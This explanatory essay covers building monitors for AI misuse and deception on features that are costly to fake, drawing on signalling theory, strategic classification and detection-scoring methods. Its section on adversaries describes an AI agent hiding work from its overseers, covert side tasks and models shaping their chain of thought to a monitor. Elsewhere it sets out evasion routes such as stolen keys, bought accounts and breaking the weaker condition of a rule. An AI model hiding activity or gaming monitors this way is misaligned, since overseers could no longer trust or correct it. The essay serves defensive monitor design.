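# Building monitors for AI misuse and deception on features that are costly to fake

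## What a monitor reads and who can change it

AI companies, email services and firms that let AI agents work on their computers don't have time to read everything that passes through their systems to find the small part that is harmful. A monitor scores messages, accounts or AI agents for signs of misuse or deception and flags some of them for action, which may mean a block, a review by a person or a ban. Its inputs are measurable properties called features. Content features come from what someone wrote or showed, such as the wording of a request, the style of a piece of code or the reasons a user gives for wanting help. Other features come from records that somebody else keeps, such as a bank's list of payments or a provider's log of who signed in from where.

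An adversary is anyone who wants a harmful case to pass as harmless. Adversaries can change most features if they try hard enough, so it matters how much they must give up to do so. This is the feature's manipulation cost, and it can take the form of money, time, risk or lost effectiveness. Rewording a request takes seconds, but a year of ordinary paid use under a real name requires much more. The approach examined here is to build monitors on features with a high manipulation cost.

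### One account, five features

Suppose someone opens an account with an AI service on Monday. On Tuesday, they ask the model to find security flaws in server software and write a program that exploits them. A monitor could read the wording of the request, the payment method, the age of the account, its links to other accounts, and the network activity that follows.

The user controls the wording and can rephrase it with almost no effort. Even without rephrasing, wording would be a weak feature because honest people write the same sentences as attackers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a developer might type before repairing a program and an attacker before breaking into one. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an app studio ran more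 than 4,700 invented dating personas on the company's Claude models. In two weeks, the personas conversed with at least 25,000 people on a service that the studio advertised as fully human. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play app. No single conversation revealed the fraud, so a monitor that read conversations one at a time could not have detected it.

The user picks the payment card, but the card issuer and the provider keep the record. Picking a card that reveals little seems easy. For example, a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, relied on virtual cards and disposable email addresses. When Anthropic banned the pool, the traffic quickly moved to a second one. A long history of settled payments should be harder to produce than a single valid card,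 since it takes months.

Nobody can make an account older than it is, because the provider's clock sets its age, but people can get hold of someone else's old account. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, a bulletin from a security company, describes a trade in "aged" accounts and in accounts that have already passed identity checks. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* reports that the identity firm Okta found sellers offering bulk discounts on stolen AI logins. The cost of manipulating account age is therefore the market price of an old account, and thieves may not pay even that. An attacker who steals a customer's API key, the code with which the customer's software calls the model, inherits the customer's whole record. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, so the account features a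 monitor would have read were genuine but belonged to someone else.

The provider largely controls the links between accounts, since it computes them from its own logs and the user may not know which ones it has found. In one case in Anthropic's report, a user drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The content classifiers did not block the work. The account itself looked more suspicious than the text. It had a randomly generated email address, had been created shortly before use, and was accessed through proxy servers that a banned account farm had also used. The account was a relay that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. The link to the account farm was therefore informative about whoever ran the relay, but it is much less clear what it implied about the scientist who wrote the grant.

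An attacker can avoid network activity only by giving up the attack, which consists of that activity. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) makes the same point about spam, where a spammer who removes the malicious link from a message defeats the purpose of sending it. But an AI provider sees network activity only when the model itself runs the commands or the user describes the results. Otherwise, the victim has the evidence.

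Some evidence suggests that what people do with a model indicates their risk better than how skilled they appear. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), as did the number of attack techniques (r = 0.27), and the choice of chat window, coding tool or programming interface made no detectable difference. The strongest marker was lateral movement, in which an intruder goes from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used the model for it averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Because the study covered only banned accounts, it does not establish that lateral movement separates harmful accounts from harmless ones. Security testers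 do the same thing with their clients' permission.

A true positive is a harmful case that the monitor flags, and a false positive is a harmless case that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of all harmless cases that the monitor flags. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page of guidance for software developers, warns that legitimate security research may occasionally trip its safeguards. If a customer organisation has not given each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, so a false positive on one person can cut off everyone else there. Features that are costly to fake also produce false positives. A student who has done nothing wrong may have only a new account and a prepaid card, and so lack the history that counts in a user's favour.

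Large providers already monitor several kinds of features at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released that September, describes a fast classifier that scans messages for dangerous topics and a slower reasoning model that assesses the messages the classifier sends it. Activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states instead of its text, check for harmful output as the model produces it. Another monitor tracks the actions of AI agents, and account-level reviewers look for patterns such as repeated attempts to do the same forbidden thing.

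### Three kinds of adversary

The person with the Monday account is misusing an AI service, and its provider runs the monitor. To disguise themselves, such a person spends money on accounts and cards, takes time to set them up, and risks a ban or prosecution. A ban alone may be only a minor setback. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to its models, the operator was back within days.

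Someone other than the AI provider monitors the sender of an AI-generated attack. If the attack is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving up a password, the recipient's mail service can read the text, the sending domain and the traffic that follows a click, but it can't see the account the attacker used to generate the email. Sending an attack also takes money and time and carries risk, though AI has reduced the time. Anthropic describes an espionage group, which it links to Russia, whose AI agents registered domains, sent phishing emails and rebuilt the group's malware whenever a security product detected it. Defenders used to slow such groups by publishing a new detection, because skilled people needed a while to rewrite a tool. Anthropic judges that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", at least where they rely on fixed descriptions of known malware. The same criminal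 may well misuse a model to produce an attack and then send it, in which case two monitors each see half of the campaign.

An AI agent can itself be the adversary, if it hides what it is doing from the people it works for. The "cost" of a disguise to an agent may be worse performance on its task, rather than money or the risk of prison, and some disguises may be beyond its abilities. OpenAI saw this loss of performance when it gave GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, mathematical puzzles to work on secretly during a programming job. The model almost always failed some puzzles that it usually solved when they were its only task.

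Relying on a model's inability to fake a feature is riskier than relying on a disadvantage to faking it, because a designer can increase the disadvantage, while the inability can disappear with the next model. One example is the chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. Its value to a monitor depends partly on its controllability, meaning how far a model can shape that text on demand while still doing its task. OpenAI tested this by giving models instructions about how to write their reasoning. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. GPT-6 Sol, released after Astra, complied in 23.2%, so the ability does not rise with every release. Even so, a designer who had relied on the 1.7% figure would soon have had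 to reconsider the monitor. These tests measure what models can do when instructed, not how often they would do it unprompted.

### Why a good feature stops working

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) states Goodhart's law, a principle from economics, as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Hardt and colleagues illustrate it with school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, so an admissions office might want to count them. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy books that nobody will read. The original correlation was real, but it held among families who had no reason to buy books for show.

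The same thing happens to a monitor. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of harmful accounts and 5% of harmless ones pay by virtual card. A monitor that flags virtual cards then catches 80% of the harmful accounts, with a false positive rate of 5%. Once adversaries work out the rule, each weighs the trouble of getting an ordinary card against the value of staying on the service. If nine in ten of those using virtual cards switch, the monitor catches only 8% of harmful accounts. Its false positive rate is still 5%, because harmless users have no reason to switch and have probably never heard of the rule.

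But how far a feature decays depends on its manipulation cost, which matters most to a designer and is missing from Goodhart's law when it is stated as a slogan. If an ordinary card had cost more than the access was worth, no adversary would have switched and the 80% would have held. Anthropic asks some users for a physical government photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie, which is harder to supply than a false name. Tom's Hardware reported that resellers of access responded by recruiting people to pass the checks. The check became a target, as the law predicts, but it is still useful because the adversary now has to find and pay someone. Keeping the rule secret is the other obvious defence, but Hardt and colleagues do not consider it robust, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from who gets accepted.

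A feature can also lose its value even if no one is trying to fake it. For years, investigators took a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded group. Anthropic now writes that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation, since a lone attacker with a capable model can produce it. Guru and colleagues expect something similar to happen with the hands-on techniques that now distinguish the riskiest accounts, and say these could become the baseline. In their sample, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although better detection may account for part of the rise.

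Three bodies of theory bear on these problems. Costly signalling theory, from economics and biology, says that for a signal to stay informative, faking it must cost dishonest senders more than they gain, while honest senders can still bear the cost of sending it. Strategic classification looks for decision rules that remain accurate after people or systems have changed their features, at a cost, in response to the rule. Performative prediction covers any predictive model whose deployment changes the data it later receives, including cases where nobody is cheating. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, a navigation app sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road becomes slow.

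### Instead of content, or beside it

The points so far might seem to favour ignoring content and monitoring payments, links and actions instead. Adversaries can easily rewrite text, honest users write the same text, and the dating personas show that harmful use can leave no trace in any one conversation.

Anthropic and OpenAI both favor combining content filters with information about the user. Anthropic concludes that a content classifier cannot be the only safeguard for advanced biology, because it cannot reliably recover a user's intent, and wants account and institutional signals added. In OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the model refuses to write a demonstration exploit for a published flaw when the request comes from an ordinary account, but gives a vetted defender working code. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that vetted access raised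 completion of such tasks from 2.4% to 92%. On a separate test of advanced cyber requests, however, the model fully completed only 3.5% even with that access, so the content of a request still matters after the provider has vetted the user.

These are design decisions by companies describing their own products, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison of the alternatives on the same traffic would be. There is also a reason in principle to keep content. Costly features mostly describe who someone is and what they have done before. With a stolen key or a bought account, both can look good, and the request itself may be the only sign that the new holder wants something the old one never did. But an adversary careful enough to acquire a clean account will probably word requests carefully too. Whether monitors should use costly features alone or with content therefore depends on how much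 content still adds once adversaries have had the chance to disguise it.

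## When a signal is hard to fake

The central condition of costly signalling theory is that faking a signal must harm the dishonest more than it benefits them. An economist worked this out for job applicants in 1973. Biologists later reached nearly the same condition for birds, after spending a long time on the idea that honest signals have to be wasteful.

### Spence's condition

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant is until some time after hiring. The employer sees only characteristics such as schooling, past jobs and age. Applicants can change some of these, such as schooling, at a cost in money, time and mental strain. They choose the amount of schooling that brings the highest wage after subtracting these costs.

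Schooling can then separate good applicants from weak ones only if it costs the good ones less. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would respond to the same wage offers in the same way, and the employer would learn nothing from an applicant's schooling.

In Spence's numerical example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Schooling of y costs the first group y and the second group y/2. The employer believes that anyone with at least y\* of schooling is worth 2, pays them 2, and pays everyone else 1. Pay depends only on whether an applicant reaches y\*, so each applicant picks either 0 or y\*. The less productive stay at 0 if 1 > 2 − y\*, which means y\* > 1. The more productive go to y\* if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, which means y\* < 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly, even though schooling in this example makes nobody more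 productive. A threshold of 1.9 sorts them no better than one of 1.1, but meeting it costs the more productive group over 70% more.

The same arithmetic applies to a monitor. Suppose that passing the monitor is worth 10 to anyone, and that a feature needed to pass costs an honest user 4 and an adversary 12. The honest user gains 6 by acquiring the feature, while the adversary would lose 2 and so doesn't acquire it. The feature therefore separates the two perfectly. Now suppose that AI cuts the adversary's cost to 3. The adversary then gains 7 by acquiring the feature, so both have it. If 1 in 100 accounts is harmful, then 1 in 100 accounts with the feature is harmful too, and checking for the feature no longer helps identify them.

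Raising the requirement doesn't help. If the designer doubles it and the costs double too, meeting it costs honest users 8 and adversaries 6. Adversaries give up only when the requirement exceeds three and a third times the original, but honest users leave at two and a half times. Before AI lowered adversaries' costs, any requirement between five-sixths and two and a half times the original would have worked.

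Assuming that passing is worth the same to everybody is a generous simplification. A criminal group may value access to a model far more than a student does, in which case a cost of 12 deters nobody. If c is the cost of the feature and b is the benefit of passing, the feature separates the honest user (H) from the adversary (A) when c_H < b_H and c_A > b_A. Both benefits depend on what the sender wants, so a feature that keeps out spammers may not stop spies. Spence similarly argues that a characteristic can be an informative signal for one kind of job but not for another.

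An employer eventually sees how each new worker performs and can correct a mistaken belief about schooling. Spence defines equilibrium as a set of employer beliefs that the resulting hires keep confirming. By contrast, an operator often never learns which of the accounts its monitor let through did harm, so a signal can fail long before anyone notices.

### The handicap principle and its correction

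A male bird gains by looking healthier than he is, so it is puzzling that females pay attention to his plumage. In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that the plumage is believable because it is a handicap. A peacock's tail wastes energy and endangers its owner, so only a strong male can survive with a large one. Zahavi called this the handicap principle and thought it covered all biological signals, even those between the cells of one body. In 1977 he added a rather different idea, that males adjust their displays to their condition because the same display burdens a weak male more than a strong one.

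Alan Grafen gave the theory a mathematical form in 1990. In his model, males know their own quality and choose how much to advertise it. Grafen derived that signals are honest, that they are costly, and that the same advertisement is more costly for a low-quality male. He concluded that honesty requires waste and that Zahavi had been right. Most biologists accepted this, including some prominent former sceptics.

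Honest signals need not be costly to send, as Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) showed in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*. A sender stays honest because of what a false signal would cost, and that cost can be high even if the true signal is free. In their simplest example, a sender of quality q can claim any quality s. The claim costs nothing if s is no higher than q, and it is fatal if s is higher. Every sender then claims exactly its true quality, at no cost. Real costs seldom rise so abruptly, but Lachmann and colleagues also proved that honest signals can be almost free when the cost rises smoothly, provided it rises steeply enough just above the true quality.

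Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argued that Grafen's equations never supported his conclusion. The equations concern marginal cost, the extra cost of a slightly larger display, and don't determine the total cost. Grafen got a positive total by separately assuming that the worst males have zero cost. The cost honest senders actually incur is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. A difference in benefits can also keep signals honest. A hungry chick gains more from a meal than a full one does, so loud begging may be worthwhile only for the hungry chick, even if it tires both equally. Penn and Számadó want biologists to abandon the handicap principle but keep Zahavi's second idea, which they consider sound and very close to Spence's model. Számadó is an author of both critiques, so they are not independent, but readers can check the free-signal example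 by hand.

This helps monitor designers, who may be able to deter adversaries without burdening honest users much. Lachmann and colleagues compare the peacock with the sparrow. Male sparrows have black bibs that advertise fighting ability and take very little to grow, but other sparrows attack a weak bird that has a large bib. A peahen can't punish a false signal this way, because a male's genetic quality shows only later, in his offspring. Low-cost signals should therefore be common where the receiver can check a claim and punish a lie. Lachmann and colleagues expect people to use costly signals in one-off dealings, for claims that nobody can check, and wherever the gain from lying exceeds the likely punishment.

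A refundable deposit works much like the sparrow's bib. Suppose a provider takes a deposit of 25 from each user and keeps it only if it finds misuse. If it catches half of adversaries and wrongly accuses 2% of honest users, the deposit costs an adversary 12.5 on average and an honest user 0.5. When passing is worth 10 to an adversary, this deters adversaries and barely affects honest users. But if the provider catches only a third of adversaries, their expected cost falls to 8.3 and the deposit deters none of them. The scheme depends on some other way of finding misuse afterwards and on a penalty large enough to deter, and a ban is a weak penalty for an operator who can return within days.

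Errors also harm honest signalers. Lachmann and colleagues show that when sparrows misread one another's bibs, rivals sometimes attack honest birds, so honest signals are no longer free. The deposit has the same flaw because every false positive costs an innocent user 25.

Another advantage of penalties is that senders cannot reduce them as easily as production costs. If a signal takes many resources to produce, every sender gains by finding a way to use fewer, and Lachmann and colleagues point out that a series of such innovations could eventually destroy the signal. When the receiver sets the penalty, the sender has no way to reduce it and the receiver has little reason to.

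### Costly signals, indices and cheap talk

The peacock's tail is the usual biological example of a costly signal, whether or not Zahavi's explanation of it is right. In computing, an email system can refuse any message until the sender's machine has spent, for example, ten seconds on a calculation. A person who sends 20 messages a day uses 200 seconds of computing and doesn't notice. A spammer who sends a million needs 10 million seconds, or about 116 days on one machine. Each message takes both senders the same computing time, so the spammer's disadvantage comes entirely from volume. That disadvantage disappears if the spammer has taken over 10,000 other people's computers, because each needs to run for only about 17 minutes and the owners pay for the electricity.

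An index is reliable because a physical or logical constraint prevents the sender from faking it, whatever the sender is willing to sacrifice. Spence uses the word more broadly, for any visible characteristic that a person cannot change, such as age. The calls of toads and stags reveal body size, apparently because anatomy prevents the animal from sounding larger than it is. Penn and Számadó advise biologists to call such a trait a putative index until someone has demonstrated the constraint. The advice is sensible, since other biologists have argued that weak stags could roar like strong ones and refrain only because they would lose more than they gained.

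Computing has indices too. No message travels faster than light, so a machine that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Its owner can make the machine look more distant by delaying the answer, but cannot make it look closer. However, response time is an index only of the machine's location, and the person controlling the machine may be on another continent. Account age has the same limitation, since an old account may have a new owner.

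Cheap talk takes almost no effort to send, whether true or false, and carries no penalty for lying. It can still be honest if sender and receiver want roughly the same thing. In *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, Bergstrom and Lachmann studied a standard model in which an animal decides whether to give something up for a relative that may need it. They found that honest signals can be cost-free under very general conditions, and that both parties then do better than with costly signals. This fits evidence that nestlings spend little energy on begging. An example in computing is a prompt that says the user has the owner's permission to test a network. Many people who write this are telling the truth, but an adversary can type the same words and shares no interest with the provider that would discourage lying.

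The sentence can stop being cheap talk if the provider sometimes asks the network's owner whether it is true, and if a false statement leads to a penalty worth avoiding. It then starts to work like the sparrow's bib. The value of content as a signal therefore depends partly on what the provider can check afterwards.

### What AI did to the cover letter

Good writing used to be a hard-to-fake signal because it took time and skill. Job applications offer unusually direct evidence of what happened when it became easier to produce. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied Freelancer.com, a site where workers bid for short jobs and attach a cover letter to each bid. In April 2023, the site gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a tool that wrote a letter tailored to the job post with one click. Employers could not see who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million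 bids over eight months for jobs in web programming and internet marketing. Cui and colleagues measured how tailored a letter was by how much its distinctive words overlapped with those in the job post.

Before the tool arrived, applicants whose letters were one standard deviation more tailored were 17% more likely to get the job. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations, and access to it helped workers who had previously sent generic letters the most. Letters became more alike, and employers reacted within the first month. The association between tailoring and callbacks (on this site, private chats that an employer opens with an applicant) fell by 52%, and the association between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

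Workers who wrote their own letters also benefited less from tailoring them. The association between tailoring and callbacks fell by 36% for letters written without the tool, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Some workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead, but employers had evidently begun to discount good letters in general. Employers who had hired on the site before the launch reduced the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, and other employers by a little over a quarter.

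Employers turned to work histories instead. The association between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past reviews, became 22% stronger. The association between that score and final offers hardly changed, and Cui and colleagues found no effect on total hiring or wages. The figures for employers compare the whole market before and after the launch. OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier, so the site's tool may not account for the entire fall. Tailoring had also never explained much of who got a callback. Its separate contribution fell from 0.028% of the variation to 0.010%.

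Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether employers had been right to value these letters. They studied coding jobs on the same site, using a language model to score how closely each letter addressed its job post and click records to measure how long the worker spent on it. Before AI writing tools spread, a letter one standard deviation stronger improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, with bids ranging from $30 to $250. Stronger letters reflected more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. After the tools spread, employers would pay much less for a strong letter, and strong letters no longer predicted success. Among letters written with the site's own tool, stronger ones tended to have taken less effort.

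AI may have changed the market in other ways, such as by making workers more productive, so Galdin and Silbert built a model of hiring based on Spence's to isolate the effect of losing the signal. Each worker has an ability and a private cost of doing the job, and chooses a bid and how much effort to put into the letter. Abler workers find the effort easier, so they write stronger letters on average, though with some noise. Employers estimate ability from the bid, the letter and the worker's public record, and weigh it against the price. Galdin and Silbert fitted the model to data from before language models spread and estimated a correlation of 0.55 between a letter's strength and its writer's ability.

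They then simulated the same market without letters. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they were at a disadvantage when employers could compare little besides price. These results are for a simulated market in which writing carries no information at all. In the real market, about half of its association with callbacks remained.

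Galdin and Silbert estimate that workers' visible characteristics, including reputation on the site, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ability. They infer ability from how workers bid and how much effort they put in, so the figure depends on the accuracy of their model. But if the figure is roughly right, the employers in the other study moved from a signal that AI had weakened to one that is harder to fake and had little to do with ability. Someone designing a monitor could make the same mistake by replacing content with records such as payment history, which may be very expensive to fake and still differ little between people who misuse a model and people who don't.

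In the simulation, employers learn nothing from writing, but AI may also make imitation easier without making it effortless. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyses this case in a purely theoretical model, where companies sell AI assistance to people of high and low ability who all want to appear able. The less able save more effort with each unit of assistance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recognition as able is worth 10 units of effort, and that each page of an application takes a weak applicant 2 units and a strong one 1. Five pages are enough to deter the weak, so the strong spend 5 units. If AI reduces the effort per page to 1 and 0.7 units, the strong must write ten pages to stand out, which takes 7 units. The signal still separates the two groups perfectly, but strong applicants are worse off than before, even though each page takes less effort. If standing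 out takes more effort than recognition is worth, strong and weak applicants may end up submitting the same thing.

Vaccari adds a second type of evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. In the least burdensome outcome where able applicants distinguish themselves from imitators, they rely on the trial first and polish their writing only if the trial is too short to deter imitators. This supports using hard-to-fake features alongside content, with content making up for their shortfall. The support is weaker than it looks, because Vaccari assumes that the trial favours able applicants more than writing does.

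In some versions of the model, requiring employers to offer longer trials leaves them knowing less about applicants, because the AI company changes its product and prices in response. It may stop serving able applicants to help weak ones blend in. Nobody has shown that this happens in practice. But sellers of old accounts and borrowed identities also choose their products and prices, so a monitor's designer should not assume that these will stay the same as the checks get stricter.

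### Four questions to ask of a feature

These questions are for a feature that already differs between harmful and harmless cases. If it doesn't, the cost of faking it is irrelevant.

1. How much would the feature cost an adversary, by the cheapest route now available? The answer should be a cost per harmful act, because one good account can serve many attacks or many customers. It also needs revising whenever a new AI tool makes the feature easier to produce.

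2. How much does it cost an honest user? Time and lost privacy count as well as money, and some honest people cannot get the feature at any price. If the honest cost is close to the adversary's, the feature can separate them only when honest users gain more from passing.

3. How much is passing worth to each of them? An adversary who expects to steal a million dollars will pay for a feature that would stop someone sending ordinary spam. The designer therefore has to say which adversary the feature should deter.

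4. Can the adversary buy the cost down or make a victim pay it? Stolen API keys and hired stand-ins are two ways of doing so. Where such a substitute exists, its price is the real manipulation cost.

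## Ranking features and measuring what it costs to change them

Security teams ranked features by how hard they are to change long before anyone tried to measure that difficulty. Bianco (2013), in *The Pyramid of Pain*, sorted the traces that intruders leave into six layers, according to how much it hurts an intruder when defenders can recognise and block each one. The bottom layer is hash values, which are short fingerprints of files that change if even one byte of the file does. The next four layers are IP addresses, domain names, the marks an attack leaves on a network or machine, and the intruder's tools. The top layer is the intruder's whole way of working, known as tactics, techniques and procedures. *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, a guide from the security company Sqrrl, explains the order by noting that intruders can easily alter code and switch addresses, but their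 techniques are "sticky and expensive" to change.

The Pyramid of Pain's "pain" depends on the defender acting on a detection. If a monitor recognises a technique but nobody reads the alert, the intruder can keep using it.

Bianco's pyramid is easy to apply, but a designer can't tell from it whether replacing a tool takes twice as much effort as replacing a domain name or a hundred times as much. The ranking may also go out of date. Anthropic described an espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware after each detection, which suggests that tools have become easier to replace than they were in 2013.

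### Scoring a detection rule

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, turned the pyramid into a scoring method in 2023 through its Center for Threat-Informed Defense. The method is called Summiting the Pyramid. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions* page describes robustness as the effort an adversary needs to evade a detection rule, counting time, resources and money. Each feature in a rule gets a level from 1 to 5:

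1. Ephemeral values, such as a hash or a file name, which the adversary can change at will.
2. Features of a tool that the adversary brings along, or of activity outside the defender's own network.
3. Features of software that was already on the defender's machines, or of activity inside the network.
4. Features that some ways of carrying out a technique always produce.
5. Features that the technique produces however the adversary carries it out.

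Scorers also assign a column based on whether the data come from an application, the part of the operating system where ordinary programs run (user mode), or its protected core (kernel mode). According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Overview*, a higher level means that the feature is harder to change, and a column further to the right means that the data source is harder to manipulate. With payment cards, an AI provider likewise has to consider both how hard it is for the user to switch cards and how hard it is to tamper with the provider's record of them.

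The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *How to Score Resistance to Adversary Evasion Over Time* examines a real rule for detecting Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for simulated attacks that criminals also use. Windows programs can pass data to each other through channels called named pipes, and the rule flags pipes whose names match patterns in Cobalt Strike's configuration files.

The scorers start with the data source. The rule relies on Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, which records an event when a program creates a pipe. They first thought this event came from user mode, but further research showed that Sysmon collects it through a kernel component, so the rule belongs in column K.

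The names score level 1 because an adversary can change them with little effort and without reconfiguring the tool. They first looked like level 2 because they seemed to belong to a tool the adversary brings. To reduce false positives, the rule also excludes pipes that Windows itself creates. This exclusion scores level 3 because tampering with those pipes would take special permissions on the victim's machine.

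The rule fires only if a name matches and the exclusion does not apply. A rule that joins conditions with AND takes the lowest of their scores, so this rule's final score is 1K. The log is trustworthy, but an adversary can evade the rule by renaming the pipe, without tampering with the log.

The scorers revised their first impression twice in one short example, so two teams could easily give the same rule different scores. The treatment of AND is more reliable because it follows from logic. An adversary escapes "A and B" by breaking whichever condition is easier to break. To escape "A or B", the adversary must avoid both conditions, which is at least as hard as avoiding the harder one alone.

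A monitor that combines content with features that are hard to fake can still be easy to evade. If it flags an account only when the wording is suspicious *and* the account is new, an adversary can escape by rewording, though the second condition may spare many honest users. A rule that flags an account for meeting *either* condition would force the adversary to fix both, but it would also flag every honest newcomer.

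### How many ways around the rule

Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, responded to complaints that robust rules raise too many false alarms. For example, intruders schedule tasks on Windows computers to keep their access, but administrators also schedule tasks routinely. Adams and colleagues advise designers to start with spanning sets, which are sets of features that appear however someone carries out the technique. Designers then choose the set most specific to malicious behaviour and add exclusions for known harmless cases. The exclusions must also rest on values that are hard to change, or an adversary can use them to avoid detection.

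The Center's version also has a separate grid for network traffic, with one column for a message's payload and one for its header, the part that computers need to deliver and interpret it. The Center ranks headers as more robust because an adversary can scramble the payload. This distinction is close to the one between content and records, so the Center in effect ranks records as more robust than content.

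Intent can't be inferred from some techniques, whatever the data source. For these, Cunningham (2026) scores sources of log data on six measures, including robustness and coverage, and treats the defender's cost of collecting the data separately. This separation is sensible because a log can be expensive to store but still easy for an adversary to avoid.

The September 2026 version addresses a different weakness. Security teams often chart the techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, and colour a technique green once they have any rule for it. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) replaces the green square with three measures. Robustness keeps its earlier meaning. Precision is how well a signal distinguishes malicious from harmless activity. Implementation coverage is the share of the known ways of carrying out a technique that the rules can detect. For example, an adversary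 can create a scheduled task through the PowerShell command language, by editing the Windows registry, with the program schtasks.exe or from an XML file. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, coverage is 2/8.

There is often a tradeoff between robustness and precision. A file hash identifies one piece of malware almost perfectly, but the adversary can change it in seconds. Logging every new scheduled task produces a signal that is hard to avoid, though most of the entries come from administrators doing their jobs.

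The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also built a calculator that reads rules written in Sigma, an open format with a large public collection, and computes all three measures automatically. The Center's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 Sigma rules that use Windows security logs and concluded that their ATT&CK labels alone do not show how deep or how good the coverage is. Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026) point out that commercial security vendors draw on crowdsourced rules like these, although nobody had systematically studied how contributors develop or vet them.

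A fraction such as 2/8 can understate how many attacks the rules catch today. If the two detected implementations account for 90% of current attacks, the rules catch 90% of them. The fraction is more informative about what happens once adversaries notice the rules. The denominator includes only known methods, because the Center used a language model to extract the implementations from ATT&CK and a public collection of attack tests. The fraction also counts all eight implementations equally, regardless of how hard each would be for an adversary to adopt.

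That last omission is the most serious. If a monitor detects only two implementations, its manipulation cost is the cost of switching to a third, however robust the signals from the first two are. Suppose an AI provider lists four ways to get access without a record of one's own: a new account with a virtual card, a bought account, a stolen API key and a reseller. A check for virtual cards covers only the first. How well it works depends on the prices of the other three, which a score from 1 to 5 doesn't provide.

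### Paying people to game a rule

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, measured the cost of changing features by paying people to change their behaviour and recording how much they changed it. They chose Kenya because many Kenyan lenders use data about how applicants use their phones to decide on small loans, and borrowers have learned to game these decisions. One fraudster spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule, then took $30,000 in a single day and disappeared.

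The researchers could not legally make loans, so they built an app that imitated a lender's. With the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi, they recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and asked them to keep the app for about 16 weeks. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls, the timing of texts and the battery level. Each week the app offered participants a "challenge", and the researchers randomly assigned what the challenge rewarded.

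In control weeks, participants earned the same amount whatever they did, which established their normal behaviour. In other weeks, the app paid them for changing one feature, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250. The researchers varied the feature and the rate, and some participants earned money by doing less of something.

Payment changed participants' behavior far more on some features than on others. The number of texts sent was 49 times as responsive to payment as the number of people called during working hours. Rewarding one feature could also change another. When the app paid for missed incoming calls, participants seemed to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them.

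To turn responses into costs, Björkegren and colleagues assumed that each further change to a feature is harder than the one before. Moving a feature by an amount d costs a person ½cd², where c is the feature's manipulation cost. If the app pays β for each unit, the person gains βd − ½cd², which is largest at d = β/c. They set β and observed d, so they could calculate c. At a rate of one cent per unit, for example, a person would move a feature by two units if c is 0.5 and by twenty if c is 0.05.

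The estimates, in cents per action squared, were 0.03 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one. The estimate for adding a second to one's average call length was about 3 million, but in these units, comparing a count of texts with an average in seconds means little. Outgoing messages were cheaper to change than incoming ones, and simple counts were cheaper than measures such as the day-to-day variation in texting. A designer of account monitors could have guessed most of this, though the size of the gaps is harder to guess.

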